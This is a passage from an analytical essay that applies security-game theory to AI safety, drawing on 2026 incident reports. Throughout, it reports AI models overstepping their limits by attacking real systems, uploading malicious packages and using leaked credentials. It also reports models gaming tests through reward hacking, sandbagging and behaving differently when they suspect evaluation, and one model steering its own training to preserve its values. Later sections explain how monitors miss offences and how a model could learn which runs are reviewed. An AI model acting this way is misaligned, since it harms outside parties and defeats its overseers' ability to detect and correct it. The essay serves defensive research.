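The models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) behaved differently. The report, from the company that makes the Claude models, examines four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its time trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. When it succeeded, 15 outside machines installed the package, and the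 model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and that their reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work.

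A threat model that considers only scheming could lead to the wrong safeguards for models like these. Suppose an operator reviews one run in ten at random and shuts down any model that has attacked outsiders. A scheming model might judge the risk too high and behave well, but a reckless model that has concluded its targets are fake would carry on because it does not expect a review to find anything wrong. Cutting off the reckless model's internet access would stop its attacks regardless of what it had concluded.

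But we can't tell from the four incidents how rare scheming is. Anthropic found them by searching transcripts, which more easily finds a model that writes down what it is doing than one that hides it. A model can also be open with its operators while deceiving everyone else. In a separate incident during AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to the maintainer of a software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance, according to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

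Other reports describe behavior closer to scheming. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research and that Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. A threat model should therefore include both the reckless model and the scheming one.

Anthropic's tests before release, like the list of targets at Los Angeles airport, left out a situation that mattered. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no intended solution within its scope. Its tests gave no warning of misbehavior this serious.

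### Asking a model what it wants

The Los Angeles police could at least ask counter-terrorism experts what an attacker might value. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what goals a misaligned AI system would pursue. Developers can question the system, but its answers may not reliably predict its behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do real harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded, because only three models showed a clear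 gap between their answers and their actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and 27 percent of notes described as private. Abdulmutallab, the bomber on Flight 253, also gave inconsistent accounts of his motives, but investigators could not repeat his situation, as testers can with a model, to see which account predicted his behavior.

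Anthropic had made this mistake itself. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed the first three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook real targets for part of the exercise. That description matched the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later showed the evidence from Mythos 5's incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent as real. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

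Changing the situation and watching what the model does is more informative. Anthropic added one piece of information and restarted the models from points in the original transcripts.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | No clear change in harmful actions |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | Never used the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
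| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, just before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading pages |
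| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped in every replay |

The two Claude models did similar things for different reasons, like the attackers in the two-target game who chose A from preference or from habit. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed it had permission, so clear instructions were an easy and effective remedy. Mythos 5 was harder to stop because a reminder lost much of its effect after the model had worked for a few turns.

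Most of these replays started in the middle of transcripts in which the model had already begun to misbehave, which could have encouraged it to continue. The replays also provide little evidence of what a model would want in a different kind of situation. N8 Programs gives the example of GLM-5.3, which chose not to cheat in training because "dishonest hacks could poison training data". Few people writing a payoff table in advance would have listed that motive.

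### Models that suspect a test

In a security game, the attacker watches the defender before striking. AI evaluators have the added problem that the attacker, a model, may recognize when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

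| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
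| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the dramatic apparent improvement from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models is real, because the newer models wrote much more often that the challenge might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

A simple example shows how misleading such a trend can be. Suppose a model never attacks outsiders when it suspects a test, but otherwise attacks them in 40 percent of situations. If it recognizes half of all tests, evaluators record attacks in 20 percent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 95 percent of tests, they record attacks in only 2 percent. The new model is just as dangerous in use, unless it also mistakes ordinary work for tests.

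Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly called its tool results fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. To correct for awareness, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the model believes that nothing is real or that someone is judging its conduct. A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not make its actions safe, because the belief can be wrong, as it was in Mythos 5's incident.

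The most direct evidence that awareness changes behavior comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment added one line to a task on which Claude models often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single task and calls the results very tentative.

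Larger evaluations have mostly measured models' awareness of being tested without measuring its effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. AISI's December report on monitoring found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

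Blind tests like the one on the Blue Line are therefore becoming harder to arrange for AI systems.

### Copies that influence each other

The basic security game has a single attacker, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model and let them read each other's work. The company therefore also needs to know whether one copy's misbehavior makes another's more likely.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that honest code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna broke this rule 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could see each other's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked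 as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

Whether agents cheat independently matters for any safeguard that relies on a second agent. Suppose harm occurs only if two agents both cheat, and each cheats 7 percent of the time when alone. If they act independently, both cheat in about 0.5 percent of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted work and copies a cheat 94 percent of the time, both cheat in about 6.6 percent of cases. An operator who tested the agents separately and assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 13.

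Rejecting cheats did not stop all later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Hiding rejected work from agents would probably help, since agents with an empty record and no statement about what the system accepts cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. Warnings from honest agents also helped, keeping the cheating rate in networks of 256 agents at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

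Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also did not appear in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Operators could reduce the risk by combining different models, but a model that resists bad examples in one setting may follow them in another. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

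### Offenses that nobody records

When rangers miss a snare, they record that there was no attack, and an AI monitor that misses an offense produces the same kind of false record. UK AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, and checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand. It treats the counts as lower bounds. Even this check may make the monitor look better than it is, because the examples leave out cheating that people also missed.

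Models seldom report their own misbehavior. They rarely admitted cheating in AISI's tests, according to the news site The Decoder. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the self-report rate at about 16 percent of the cases that warranted a report, and at zero for the most serious misbehavior.

The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on where it searched. It first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No park could search nearly as thoroughly, but the scan relied on signs of internet access to select transcripts and on another Claude model to review them.

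An AI monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. The same monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack. As far as Anthropic could tell, neither model was trying to fool a monitor.

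Monitoring may also get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening. A drop in recorded offenses could therefore mean better behavior or worse detection, much as finding fewer snares per kilometer could mean that poachers were deterred or only that rangers walked more.

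### What a red team can stand in for

AI red teams stand in for real attackers, as the volunteers in the pirate game and the Coast Guard's mock terrorists did. When testers tell a model to attack a safeguard, they supply the goal, so the test shows what the model can do with that goal but not whether it would ever adopt the goal on its own. As with the Coast Guard's team, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, especially if the model didn't try hard.

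Instructed attackers can also be the wrong kind of adversary to test against. A model told to commit sabotage knows its target would object, whereas Mythos 5 argued in its written reasoning that its actions were harmless. A monitor that had performed well against instructed saboteurs might still accept such reasoning, and Anthropic now considers it crucial to test monitors against this threat.

UK AISI also tries to observe what models do without being told to misbehave. It has built simulations of models doing safety research inside an AI company and used them to test whether several Claude models would sabotage the work. This is more like studying real poachers than paid volunteers, but that advantage is lost if a model recognizes the simulation, because volunteers also know they are in an experiment.

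When a model does not attack, evaluators should ask why. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the test by Järviniemi and colleagues, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Its score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the attack more than the model's restraint. OpenAI's later models were more capable and attacked more often.

### Planning for the worst or for what is likely

The argument for worst-case planning is strong here because the defender has so little reliable information about the attacker. Models give inconsistent answers when questioned, and tests become less useful as models learn to recognize them. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that a deceptive model that recognizes tests may appear benign until deployment. Like a maximin strategy, a control protocol that limits what the model can do doesn't require an estimate of the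 model's goals. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, the operator may also have no later chance to correct a wrong estimate.

The 2026 incidents support this argument. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, likewise considers such incidents more about containment than about the attacker. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) requires test environments to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

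Anthropic intended to isolate its models, but a configuration error defeated the plan. Maximin's guarantee in the two-target game likewise failed when the patrol missed some of its trips. Operators who plan for the worst model should also allow for their own mistakes, for instance with a monitor that raises an alarm when a supposedly isolated model reaches the internet. UK AISI made repairs of this kind. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

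One argument for modeling likely behavior is that operators can't apply the strictest safeguard to every task and still get useful work done, so they need some idea of which tasks and models are most dangerous. For example, Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they would have blocked the whole test too, because they would have triggered while the models were still reading their instructions. This is why the company doesn't use the filters in such tests.

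Studying likely behavior can also reveal easy remedies that a worst-case planner would have no reason to look for. A single note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay. Vaid's experiments suggest that operators should be careful about which past work agents can see. Neither measure would do much against a determined schemer, but none of the recorded incidents involved one.

Unlike an airport, an AI company sees its attacker act many times a day, so it can learn from the attacker's behavior. A method like SHARP, which began cautiously in the poaching game and gave the data more weight as they accumulated, therefore suits an AI company better than pure maximin. The argument for learning is weakest where one failure would be disastrous and the model could benefit from behaving well in tests. In those cases, the worst-case plan should set the limits on what the model can access, and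 evidence about its likely behavior should guide other decisions, such as where to put human reviewers and what to correct in training. Evidence that a model behaves well should not by itself justify removing these limits, since a model that recognized tests and behaved well only during them would produce the same evidence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers can test particular assumptions about an attacker that security agencies had to leave untested for years. No agency could rerun the Terminal 3 gunman's attack with an officer posted at the escalator, but Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the moment before it chose its plan, change one line and count the results. It could also ask separate copies of the model to judge the same evidence.

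Running many tests is less of an advantage than it seems. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Yet when Anthropic later built a test around the conditions of the incidents, with an automated tester trying to provoke misbehavior, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Thousands more tests of the usual kind might have missed this behavior, even though it was easy to produce once somebody knew which situation to create.

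Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, which they can't do with a poacher, but this doesn't yet establish what the model's goals are. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view, thinks researchers can usually find hidden goals they have deliberately planted in models. But he suspects that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what more capable models will require. Anthropic used two methods to read Mythos 5's internal states and found weak signs that the model was less sure that it was in a simulation than its output indicated. The company puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

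A larger difference is that an AI company can retrain the attacker, whereas dehorning makes a rhino less valuable to poachers without changing the poachers. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward stopping at a boundary. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version scored about 4.1. Anthropic had left out some early exercises of this kind, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now calls that a mistake.

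A model trained on its observed behavior may have a reason to mislead its trainers, as an attacker can mislead a defender who learns from his choices. Such deception is worthwhile only when the later gains make up for what the deceiver gives up at first. A model that millions of people will use could have far more opportunities after training than it has exercises during training, so a scheming model might benefit from pretense where a human attacker would not. Vaid cites earlier research in which models penalized for cheating learned to conceal it, so less visible cheating after retraining doesn't by itself show that the training worked.

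The AI attacker also changes with each release, whereas poachers aren't replaced all at once by a more capable generation. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to being told about a test, but Fable 5.2 reacted strongly, so an adversary model fitted to one version may be wrong for the next.

AI models learn from public text, which may include research on how people test and monitor them. This makes the surveillance assumption more plausible for an AI model than for most of the human attackers in the seven cases. An operator should plan as though the model knows what kind of monitor it faces and what share of its work people review. As in a security game, the plan can still work if the model doesn't know which runs people will review. That secret is hard to keep if the model writes or runs the software that picks the runs, because it would then be like a ranger who knows tonight's route and can tell the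 poachers.
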